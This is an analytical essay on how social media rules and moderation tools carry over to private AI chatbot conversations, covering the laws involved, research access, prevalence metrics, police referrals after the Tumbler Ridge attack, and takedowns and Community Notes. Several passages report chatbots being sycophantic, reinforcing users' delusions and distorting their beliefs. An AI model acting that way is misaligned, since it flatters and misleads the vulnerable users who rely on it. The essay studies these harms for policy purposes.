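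A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta contests the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves. The maker of a companion chatbot couldn't easily argue this, since its own model writes the messages that keep users talking. It may therefore be easier to sue an AI company over design than to sue a platform, even though design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot.

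The settlement's terms, however, can't easily be applied to AI because young people use it differently, experts told the Associated Press in Broadband Breakfast's *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026). Some safeguards have carried over anyway, including age checks and restricted accounts for minors. OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026, almost four years after launching ChatGPT. The accounts don't allow romantic conversations or any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user, neither of which has a close equivalent in a social media feed.

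### Which services the regulations cover

Lawsuits usually follow harm, while regulations can require precautions in advance. But regulations apply only to services that fit their definitions, and the main European laws on social media define the services they cover partly by who can see the content.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets additional duties for online platforms, which are services that store information for a user and disseminate it to the public at that user's request. Disseminating to the public means making information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. A Facebook post meets this definition, but an ordinary ChatGPT answer does not. If the user publishes the chat on a platform, the rules cover it as a post.

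The EU's Digital Services Act also covers search engines, which could include assistants that search the web. The preamble to the EU's AI Act gives one example of such a search engine, a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines what it finds into a single answer. The strictest duties, such as assessing risks to public health and to minors, start once the European Commission designates a search engine or platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function.

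Under the Munich court's reasoning, Google could owe a search engine's duties for its whole service and still be legally responsible for an overview as its author, rather than as a mere host.

The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users can encounter one another's content, and services that search more than one website or database. As the Grok case showed, this generally leaves out one-to-one exchanges with a chatbot that doesn't search the internet. But in November 2024, Ofcom told companies that the Act covers sites where people create chatbots and make them available to other users. Two teenagers could therefore have almost the same private conversation under different rules, if one talks to a company's chatbot and the other to a character designed by another user.

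The table shows how these laws, and two written with AI in mind, apply to the advice to cure migraine by fasting for three days. A law can cover a service without requiring it to remove the advice. The Online Safety Act, for example, deals with illegal content and content harmful to children, and bad medical advice to an adult is often neither.

| Law | What brings a service within it | Advice in a public post | Advice in a private answer |
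|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, platform duties | Storing users' content and disseminating it to the public | Covered | Not covered unless the user publishes it |
| EU Digital Services Act, search duties | Searching, in principle, all websites | Covered if it appears in search results | Possibly covered if the assistant searches the web |
| UK Online Safety Act | Sharing content between users, or searching several sites | Covered | Covered if the assistant searches the web or another user made the chatbot |
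| EU AI Act, transparency duties | People interacting with AI, or certain AI-made content | Some labelling duties may apply if AI made it | Users must know they are talking to AI |
| California's companion chatbot law | A chatbot that can meet a user's social needs over time | Not covered | Covered if the chatbot is a companion |

The AI Act fills some of the gap, because its duties apply whether or not a system's output reaches an audience. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI and bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. But it gives injured people little direct help. As LG München I noted, they can complain to a regulator under the Act but must rely on other laws to get a court to stop a false statement.

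American states have gone furthest in regulating the conversation itself. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by its ability to sustain a relationship with a user, so it may cover some general assistants too. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the companion is not a person, but leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

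These laws apply no matter how few people see a message. But their definitions are based on companionship, so they can fail to cover a homework assistant that a lonely teenager has started to confide in.

### Whether chatbot bills repeat old mistakes

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). The report is from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. Ambrose argues that many of the bills copy measures that failed on social media, such as age verification for everyone, content restrictions and outright bans for minors. In her view, these cut children off from useful tools, inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal data. She also opposes mandatory time limits and warning labels, and thinks legislators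 scapegoat sycophancy.

She would prefer that parents mark a child's device once, so that apps and websites receive a signal that the user is underage. She also supports better parental controls, disclosure of paid content, standards for chatbots that offer professional services, and rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide. She gives qualified support to the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026. It would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications.

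Her objection is strongest on time limits. A two-hour daily limit is a crude but reasonable restriction on a feed whose harm builds up as people scroll. But an assistant can give someone who takes insulin dangerous advice in two minutes, while a student may spend three hours with it on an essay without harm. The evidence on crisis replies suggests that the length of a single conversation matters more than the daily total.

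A social media platform can't rewrite what a teenager's friends post, but an AI company can train its model to be less sycophantic, as Anthropic has done. Legislators therefore have reason to ask companies to test for sycophancy. A legal ban would be hard to apply because nobody has defined how much agreement is too much.

Not all chatbot laws copy social media rules. California's three-hour reminders resemble the break prompts on social media apps, but its crisis protocol responds to what happens in the conversation, and ITIF itself recommends rules of that kind. *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* (Weiner, 2026) proposes comprehensive privacy law and large civil penalties for injuring children. Weiner agrees that companies should make chatbots safe by design, but thinks they will do so only if their business model changes. Penalties would leave companies,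 rather than legislators, to work out which safeguards are effective, but they work only if someone can prove that a conversation caused the injury.

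## Finding harm that only the user and the company can see

To prove that a conversation caused an injury, or to find out how often such injuries happen, someone first has to obtain the conversation. Normally only the user and the company have it, and either may have reasons not to share it.

### What outsiders can collect

Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, compares the two situations in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026). Researchers can study a social media algorithm from outside, at least for public profiles, by collecting what it shows people. They could count copies of the fasting post, for example, and read the replies. If an assistant gives the same advice to 60,000 people, researchers can study it only if those people share their chats.

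Even on social media, researchers depend on access that companies can take away. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

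The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to obtain both public and private data to study systemic risks, such as threats to public health. But an assistant's provider has to share data in this way only if the European Commission designates the assistant as a very large platform or search engine.

AI companies mostly test their own products. Belli points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, an AI safety law, rely mainly on self-assessment. The company picks the method, decides what counts as harmful behaviour and publishes the result without outside confirmation. He contrasts this with food, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities test samples.

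The comparison is a good argument for independent standards, but assistants are harder to sample than food. An inspector who tests one jar of jam learns something about every jar in the batch. An assistant's answer depends on the question and on what the user said earlier, so inspectors who ask their own questions may learn little about what other people were told.

### Donated and public conversations

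Researchers can ask users for their chats. In Europe, Article 15(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people recruited through Prolific requested their full ChatGPT histories and donated them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a larger collection of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

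That is about 160 conversations per person, enough to follow how someone's use changes over months. But after removing people with very short histories, the researchers had 1,057 users, and a sample of that size easily misses rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 5,000, a random sample of 1,057 has about an 81% chance of including nobody affected.

People who donate their chats are not a random sample of users either. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats with participants who did not. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves, while people with higher wellbeing were less likely to donate. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically, but that works only if they measured whatever made people donate.

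Donors also choose which chats to hand over, unless a study requires the full history. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI and kept 145, after excluding very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The transcripts did not include the settings users or companies had given each character, so the researchers couldn't tell how far those settings explained a reply. For the study of delusional conversations described earlier, Moore and colleagues found some of their 19 participants through journalists who had already investigated their cases. People who are still deluded may not think they have anything to report.

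Public datasets are much larger. WildChat, the source of the conversations in *WILDCLAIMS*, gives people free use of a chatbot if they let researchers collect their chats. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the extended version runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and includes the country and time of each conversation. It has about 2.6 million users and, judging by its full name, WildChat-4.8M, about 4.8 million conversations, or fewer than two per user on average. With so few conversations per person, it is poor for studying dependence, though good for studying what people ask. People may also confide less in a chatbot if they know that strangers will read their chats.

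*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes another dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations with 25 models but records less about their context. Many of those conversations come from a website where people compare chatbots, and people testing a chatbot may behave differently from people who need its help.

### Test accounts and surveys

Testers can also create accounts and pose as users. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens this way and found that it failed in five key areas. Testers can choose what to ask and don't need anyone's private messages. But as with the audits of false claims, the failure rates in these tests don't show how often real teenagers ask the questions the testers ask. A new account also has no history,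 so a short test can't reproduce what happens after months of conversation.

A compromise is to recruit people to talk to a chatbot that the researchers control. In the second part of *When Chatbots Accommodate*, 110 participants talked every week for four weeks to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. The researchers could see every message, but the chatbot was not a commercial product, and four weeks is short compared with how long people had used chatbots in many of the cases that have reached the courts.

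Surveys reach people who wouldn't donate a transcript. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Of those who had used either, 20% had asked for advice about their mental health or wellbeing. This suggests that a study of companion apps alone would miss most of the children who confide in AI. But a survey can't show what the chatbot replied, and a child who received bad advice may not know that it was bad.

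### How a company can study chats without reading them

Companies hold all the conversations, but people at the company shouldn't read them freely. Anthropic's researchers published a way around this in 2024, a system called Clio. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and groups those that are close together.
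3. The model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that come from too few users or conversations, and the model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone.
5. The model sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse without opening a conversation.

The researchers applied Clio to a million Claude conversations. Developing web and mobile applications was the largest category, at over 10%. Education made up over 7% and business strategy nearly 6%. They also found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would have missed the pattern.

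To protect privacy, Clio shows analysts only groups that contain many users, so it may miss a harm that affects only a handful. A company can instead have a model check every conversation for one particular problem, as Sharma and colleagues did when they searched 1.5 million chats for signs that Claude was distorting people's beliefs. In both cases, the company chooses the questions and decides whether to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The transcripts also don't show what users did afterward.

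Outside researchers could send such a system their own questions and receive only grouped results. The company would no longer control what gets studied, and no one else would be given the chats. Someone independent would still have to check that the model labelled the chats correctly.

### Counting messages, conversations or users

Platforms usually measure how much harmful content people see by its prevalence, which is the share of all views that are of content breaking a particular rule. Meta estimates this by having reviewers judge the content in a random sample of views. Facebook's first published figure for hate speech, for the third quarter of 2020, was 10 or 11 views in every 10,000.

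A random sample of views is more informative than the number of hate speech posts a platform removed. Removals can rise because there is more hate speech or because the company has become better at finding it. A sample of views also includes posts that the platform missed, and it gives more weight to posts that more people saw.

Only one person usually sees an assistant's answer, so the closest equivalent to a view is a message the assistant sends. But a company could also count the conversations that contain a harmful message, or the users who receive one. Suppose 1,000 people have 10,000 conversations with an assistant in a week, and it sends them 100,000 messages. The table compares two ways harm could occur.

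| What happened | Share of messages | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people each received one harmful message | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| One person received 200 harmful messages over 10 conversations | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The second week was ten times worse than the first when measured by messages, but twenty times better when measured by users. A company that could choose its measure after seeing the results could make either week look good.

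The best unit for measuring harm depends on the harm. A single wrong answer about insulin can injure someone, so it makes sense to count messages. When a chatbot reinforces a delusion, each reply may look harmless alone, so the conversation is a better unit. Judging dependence requires following a user across many conversations.

Counts of users also depend on the period they cover. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning covers one week. Assuming the total number of users stayed the same, the yearly figure would be 0.15% if the same people showed those signs every week and 7.8% if they were different people each week. A useful report would therefore give all three shares, the period, and the error rate of the program that did the counting.

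### What companies have disclosed

Most published figures are totals with nothing to compare them to. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house between January and June 2026. That total doesn't show how common such material is without the number of uploads and requests OpenAI checked.

The industry's own guidance would do little to change this, because none of the figures it recommends is a prevalence rate. *Transparency reporting for generative AI* (Tech Coalition, 2026), voluntary guidance from an association funded by technology companies, covers only child sexual exploitation and abuse. It recommends that companies publish how much abusive content they acted on, how many accounts they acted on, and how many reports they made to authorities. It also encourages AI companies to report separately what they found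 in training data and in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This separation is valuable because a company that tests its model thoroughly could otherwise appear to have more abusive users than it does.

Regulators can demand more information from companies. In October 2025, eSafety used legal notices to ask four companion chatbot companies, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, about the previous three months. Character.AI reported 37 people working on trust and safety, and Chai the equivalent of 6.5. Chub AI and Nomi had nobody dedicated to it. Three of the four companies did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a prompt, and Chub AI did not look for it.

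The notices revealed less about how much harm occurred. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm, Chai 28 and Nomi two. On social media, anyone who sees a post can report it, but in a private chat only the user can, and they may be in distress or have asked for the harmful material. Nomi's two reports are therefore very weak evidence of how safe it was.

eSafety also asked how often the companies' detection tools made mistakes. Chub AI didn't know, Nomi no longer kept records, and Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it tested prevalence but that its methods did not produce a single error rate. The notices still had some effect. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Character.AI introduced age checks there and stopped under-18s from using its chat.

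California will require companion chatbot operators to report annually from July 2027. Most such laws require counts of referrals to crisis services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* warns that these counts may be wrong because chatbots miss indirect statements. In one test, a chatbot treated "I wonder about death lately" as a philosophical question. A company whose chatbot misses more people in crisis could report fewer referrals and look safer.

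### When a user describes a plan to hurt someone

To measure these harms better, a person or program has to examine private conversations. This conflicts with privacy most when it could lead to a call to the police. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he is going to hurt his former manager on Friday. The table compares what different listeners in the United States would know and what legal duties they would generally have.

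| Listener | What they know | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | His character and circumstances, and perhaps whether he owns a gun | Usually no duty to report |
| Therapist | His history, interpreted with professional training | A duty to warn or protect in 29 states, and permission to do so in 17 |
| Platform where he posts it | The post, his account and other people's replies | May tell police in an emergency, but generally need not |
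| Assistant's maker | The conversation and perhaps earlier ones | May tell police in an emergency, but generally need not |

The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff*, a California case about a patient who told his doctors he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff and then did so. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, explains that the court required therapists to take reasonable care to protect any reasonably identifiable victim whom a patient seriously threatens. Therapists in California can now satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

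Lior supports a narrow version of this duty for AI companies. She argues that it would be easier to justify than the therapist's duty, because technology companies owe their users less confidentiality. That may be true in law, but a user reported by a company could lose as much as a patient reported by a therapist. Belli notes that social media companies infer interests from users' behavior, whereas chatbot users state their interests directly and sometimes share secrets they have told nobody else.

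Governments can already obtain some of these chats, so private conversations with a chatbot are not confidential in the way that a session with a therapist is. OpenAI received 75 requests for user content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 cases. It received 146 requests in the first half of 2026, which is still few for a service with over a billion users.

#### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. Human reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter from OpenAI's policy chief to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The company therefore banned the account without telling the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only later. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge,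 British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would now refer the same account to the police. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised that it had not referred the account. The provincial government sued OpenAI in September, according to *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post. Victims' families have also sued.

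A referral might not have prevented the attack. The law professor Robert Diab notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had answered several mental health calls at her home and had seized guns there, which the lawful owner later got back. Diab takes this as evidence that the people closest to her understood the risk far better than OpenAI could. But the police apparently did not know about the chats, and OpenAI did not know about the guns. A referral would have given the police both pieces of information eight months before the attack.

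#### How review works now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained reviewers read it in context. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. A case no longer has to include a named target, method and time to qualify.

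OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. The company linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Police held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies the accusation and objects that investigators received only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right about this, investigators would find it hard to tell whether the farmer was making plans or playing along with a story.

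Anthropic also refers users to the police. In August 2026, it reported a man in San Francisco who had claimed to own a rifle and to have the company's chief executive "in his sights". He told a newspaper that he was joking, and police did not charge him. In Florida, a woman faces a felony charge for allegedly telling Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She had been using Claude as a diary, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). The article relied on the arrest report and noted that Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

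#### Whether companies should report more

Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, thinks the police should decide which threats are credible. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, he proposes that AI companies file reports of suspicious activity, as banks do for suspicious transactions. He argues that a long conversation shows more about someone's intentions than a search for "how to bomb" does. He also says OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer transcripts that might reflect badly on its product, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company.

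The main argument against a lower threshold is that most people who write about violence are not planning any. Some are writing novels, venting or joking. Even trained clinicians predict violence poorly, and a company's reviewers usually know much less about the person. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that more reports could overwhelm the police. OpenAI has said that an interrogation can be very distressing for someone who turns out to be harmless. People might also stop telling assistants about violent thoughts, including some whom an assistant could have persuaded to seek help.

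Mandatory reporting raises two further problems in the United States. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, thinks companies required to search for crimes might become agents of the government, which would make their searches unconstitutional. A company might also monitor less so that it never learns anything it has to report. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse, but a duty that applies only after a human reviewer has seen a threat would still give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers.

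Diab considers a compromise in which companies report to an independent agency, whose trained threat assessors decide whether to involve the police. He objects that the agency would still depend on companies scanning millions of private chats. The voluntary standards he prefers also depend on that scanning, which companies already do. An agency would at least leave the final decision to trained assessors with no commercial interest in the product.

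Companies can also respond without calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone is fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A Canadian bill, C-34, would require chatbots to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to seriously hurt someone and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people, but its text (Parliament of Canada) does not require the chatbot's maker to call the police. These measures can have a much lower threshold than a police report, because ending a novelist's conversation by mistake does far less harm than sending officers to the novelist's door. However, they do little to stop a person who has already decided to attack, and the company may have less warning if that person moves to another service.

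The man who threatens his former manager names a victim and a date, which makes a strong case for urgent human review, and for calling the police unless the rest of the conversation clearly shows that he isn't serious. The threshold for vaguer threats is harder to set because it depends on how many false alarms accompany each real plot. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing its error rates. C-34 would require social media companies to disclose their criteria for notifying the police and how often they do so, but not how many of those warnings proved correct.

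## Moderation tools that depend on a public post

A company that finds a harmful answer in a private conversation has to decide what to do about it. Social media platforms have spent years developing tools to handle harmful posts, but many of those tools work only because the posts are public.

### What a tool needs

These tools depend on up to four things: a fixed item, such as a post that stays the same for everyone who opens it; an audience that hasn't seen it yet; bystanders outside the exchange who can object or add context; and a network signal. Checking whether a private conversation supplies what a tool needs helps to judge whether that tool could work on an assistant.

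An assistant's answer doesn't change once the model has written it, and the company usually stores a copy. But the answer's only reader has normally seen it before anyone else could act. There are no bystanders, and nobody has reshared it.

| Tool | What it needs | What a private conversation lacks | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | A fixed item and an audience still to be reached | The remaining audience | Refusal |
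| Downranking | A fixed item and an audience still to be reached | The remaining audience | Retraining the model to give the answer less often |
| Limits on resharing | People who pass the item on | Any sharing to slow down | Retraining |
| Fact-check labels | A fixed item that more people will see | The remaining audience | Cited sources, or a correction within the answer |
| Community Notes | The same, and bystanders who write and rate notes | The remaining audience and the bystanders | Cited sources, or a correction within the answer |
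| Reports from users | Someone who sees the item and objects to it | Everyone except the user | The user's own rating or report |
| Detection by sharing patterns | A network signal | The signal | Patterns in how accounts use the assistant |

If the user publishes the chat, the platform that hosts the copy can use all of these tools on it.

### Takedown

A takedown stops a post from reaching more people, so its value depends on how many would still have seen it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how long illegal posts stayed up in 2024, using records that platforms file under the EU's Digital Services Act. The estimated average was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. More than 90% of the YouTube cases were copyright violations, and YouTube's average for hate speech was 12 days.

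The researchers then simulated how illegal posts would spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts based on Twitter data. Takedowns cut exposure by 95% to 100% when the average delay was under nine hours, but by only about 60% when it was a day. Takedowns as slow as those on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube made no significant difference to how much illegal content was in users' feeds.

Real posts on Facebook suggest an even smaller benefit. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) tracked posts by 2,551 American news sources around the January 2021 Capitol riot. Posts received 90% of their reactions, comments and shares within 30 hours. Before the riot, removed posts had typically been up for 21 hours, and removing them prevented only 21% of their predicted engagement. The researchers couldn't tell whether Facebook or the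 author had removed a post. Their daily checks could also miss posts that disappeared within hours, which would make takedowns look less effective than they were.

Rizoiu and Schneider (2023) were more hopeful in *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content?* They estimated that moderating a post after 24 hours could still prevent up to half of the further harmful posts it sets off, but agreed that faster moderation is always better.

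An assistant's answer usually reaches its whole audience within seconds. Deleting it from the chat history would stop the user from rereading it, and might stop the model from building on it, but nobody else was going to see it. The nearest substitute is a refusal. Unlike a takedown, it can prevent all of the exposure, because it comes before the user has read anything. But the company has to recognise the harm in advance, without any reaction from readers, and a filter cautious enough to do this will also block some harmless answers.

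### Downranking and limits on resharing

Facebook ranks the posts in each user's feed by relevance score, and downranking makes a post less likely to appear near the top. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* measured engagement with groups and websites after fact-checkers found they had shared at least two false articles within 90 days. Engagement per post fell by 16% to 31% for groups, depending on how the researchers identified them, and engagement per article fell by about 45% for websites.

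Total engagement with the groups' posts did not decline over the year. Engagement with the websites eventually fell, but it followed the same pattern on Twitter, which had no partnership with fact-checkers. A group could also recover its reach by deleting the offending post.

Platforms can limit resharing by slowing the spread of posts that are moving quickly, or by showing a post to fewer people once it has been reshared several times. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes a more drastic experiment, in which researchers removed all reshared posts from some American users' Facebook feeds for three months around the 2020 election. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but they knew less about current events. Their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change.

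In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) reduced by about 70% how much volunteers saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. This had no measurable effect on any of the outcomes they tracked, including belief in false claims.

According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Meta had also introduced 63 emergency measures for the election, which by one estimate had already cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. The experiment therefore tested a small additional reduction over three months. It gives good reason not to assume that fewer views of false posts mean fewer false beliefs, but it doesn't show that downranking is useless.

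A private conversation has no other posts to rank above a harmful answer and no shares to slow down. Retraining the model can still reduce how many people see such an answer, as downranking does for a post. If an assistant wrongly advises 5% of users to fast and retraining cuts that to 2%, 60% fewer people receive the advice, but those who do still see it just as prominently. An assistant that searches the web can also give less weight to unreliable pages, which is closer to downranking, although it applies to the sources rather than the answer.

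### Fact-check labels and Community Notes

A fact-check label warns readers about a post but leaves it up. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in total. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. Even among participants who trusted fact-checkers least, belief fell by 12.9%. But these experiments labelled a high proportion of the false headlines, whereas professional fact-checkers can check only a fraction of what people share.

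Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in April 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes, a system already used on X. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since late 2025, X has also let AI accounts write notes, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, but people still rate them.

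Once a note appears, people share the post much less. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, estimated that notes on X cut subsequent reposts by 62%. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated a 46.1% reduction by comparing each noted post with a weighted average of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared.

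Over a post's whole life, however, Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by only 11.6% and views by 5.5%. The drop in reposts is about a quarter of the 46.1% drop after a note appeared, so roughly three-quarters of reposts must have happened before the note. Views fell by 13.5% after the note, which suggests that about three-fifths of them came before it.

In Chuai and colleagues' data, notes took an average of 61.4 hours to appear, and only 10.1% of them ever did. ISD's *The trust-consensus paradox* reports a median delay of more than 15 hours, though a few very late notes can pull an average far above the median. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no sign that notes reduced engagement with misleading tweets, and suggests delay as a plausible reason. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand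 Community Notes* cites delays and the small number of published notes as grounds for "serious doubts" about how well the system can address harmful misinformation. The Board did not evaluate how Meta's notes had performed in the United States.

Public notes can also embarrass people into deleting a post. In a study of 264,600 posts on X, described by the University of Rochester, users were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose notes stayed private.

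Meta's notes apply only to public, unpaid posts, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*. In a private chat, only the user could write or rate a note, and the assistant's answer has no author whom a note could embarrass. An AI company also has less need for labels. A platform labels a post because it doesn't want to rewrite or remove what someone else wrote, but an AI company that knows its assistant's answer is false can have the assistant give a different one.

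An assistant can still tell users when the evidence is weak, cite sources they can check, or correct itself later in the conversation. But the correction often comes from the same model that made the mistake, whereas a Community Note has to satisfy people who disagree with each other.

### Reports from users

Anyone who sees a post can report it, but the platform may leave it up. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested this by reporting illegal content to large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. The platforms removed only about half of it, according to *Rights without reach* (HateAid, 2025). The French child protection organisation e-Enfance is a "trusted flagger", which means that platforms in the EU must give its reports priority. More than half of the content it reported to Snapchat, YouTube and Facebook stayed online, as did nearly three-quarters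 of what it reported to X (e-Enfance, 2026). Both organisations judged for themselves what platforms should remove, and the platforms may have disagreed.

Even so, reports help platforms find posts they would otherwise miss. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms say they typically act within 24 hours of a report. Much of the delay in removing illegal posts therefore probably occurs before anyone notices them.

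Suppose one reader in 1,000 reports bad medical advice. A post with 10,000 readers will get about ten reports, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. A single report can be enough for the platform to remove the post for everyone. If an assistant gives the same advice in 10,000 private conversations, its maker will also get about ten reports, but each will concern a different answer. To help the other 9,990 people, the maker must first realise that the ten answers have a common cause.

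The reporting rate is also likely to be lower in private, because the only person who can report an answer may be happy with it. A man whose assistant takes his side against his wife has no reason to report it. Someone who believes a false medical answer doesn't know it is false, and someone who wanted help with a threatening letter got what they asked for. If these exchanges were public, the wife, a doctor or the target of the letter could report them.

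Users have given thumbs-up ratings to potentially harmful Claude conversations, which suggests that ratings can also miss harm. A thumbs-down can alert the company to a rude reply or unwanted sexual content, but a satisfied user is unlikely to report sycophancy. Relatives sometimes discover a harmful conversation later, so companies should accept reports from them too.

AI companies have not always made reporting easy. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) examined the policies of 14 generative AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. Six explained how to report copyright violations, but only five explained how to report harmful output more generally.

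### Appeals

People can also challenge a platform's decision to remove or restrict what they post. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The error rate for all decisions is probably much lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong.

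Only five of the 14 AI tools that Gao and colleagues studied clearly explained how to appeal without taking legal action. Most of these appeals covered account restrictions rather than blocked prompts or answers. DreamStudio, an image generator, told users unhappy about blurred pictures to try a different prompt.

The researchers also analysed 130 Reddit discussions about moderation by AI tools. One user had waited five months for OpenAI to restore an account. Others had asked a chatbot why it had blocked their request and received an explanation that made no sense. People who discuss moderation on Reddit are probably more dissatisfied than most users, so these accounts are not evidence of how common such problems are.

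Gao and colleagues collected the policies in September and December 2024, and some of the tools may have improved their procedures since. But Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests that independent review still focuses on social media. The centre, which settles disputes under the Digital Services Act, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but no AI assistants.

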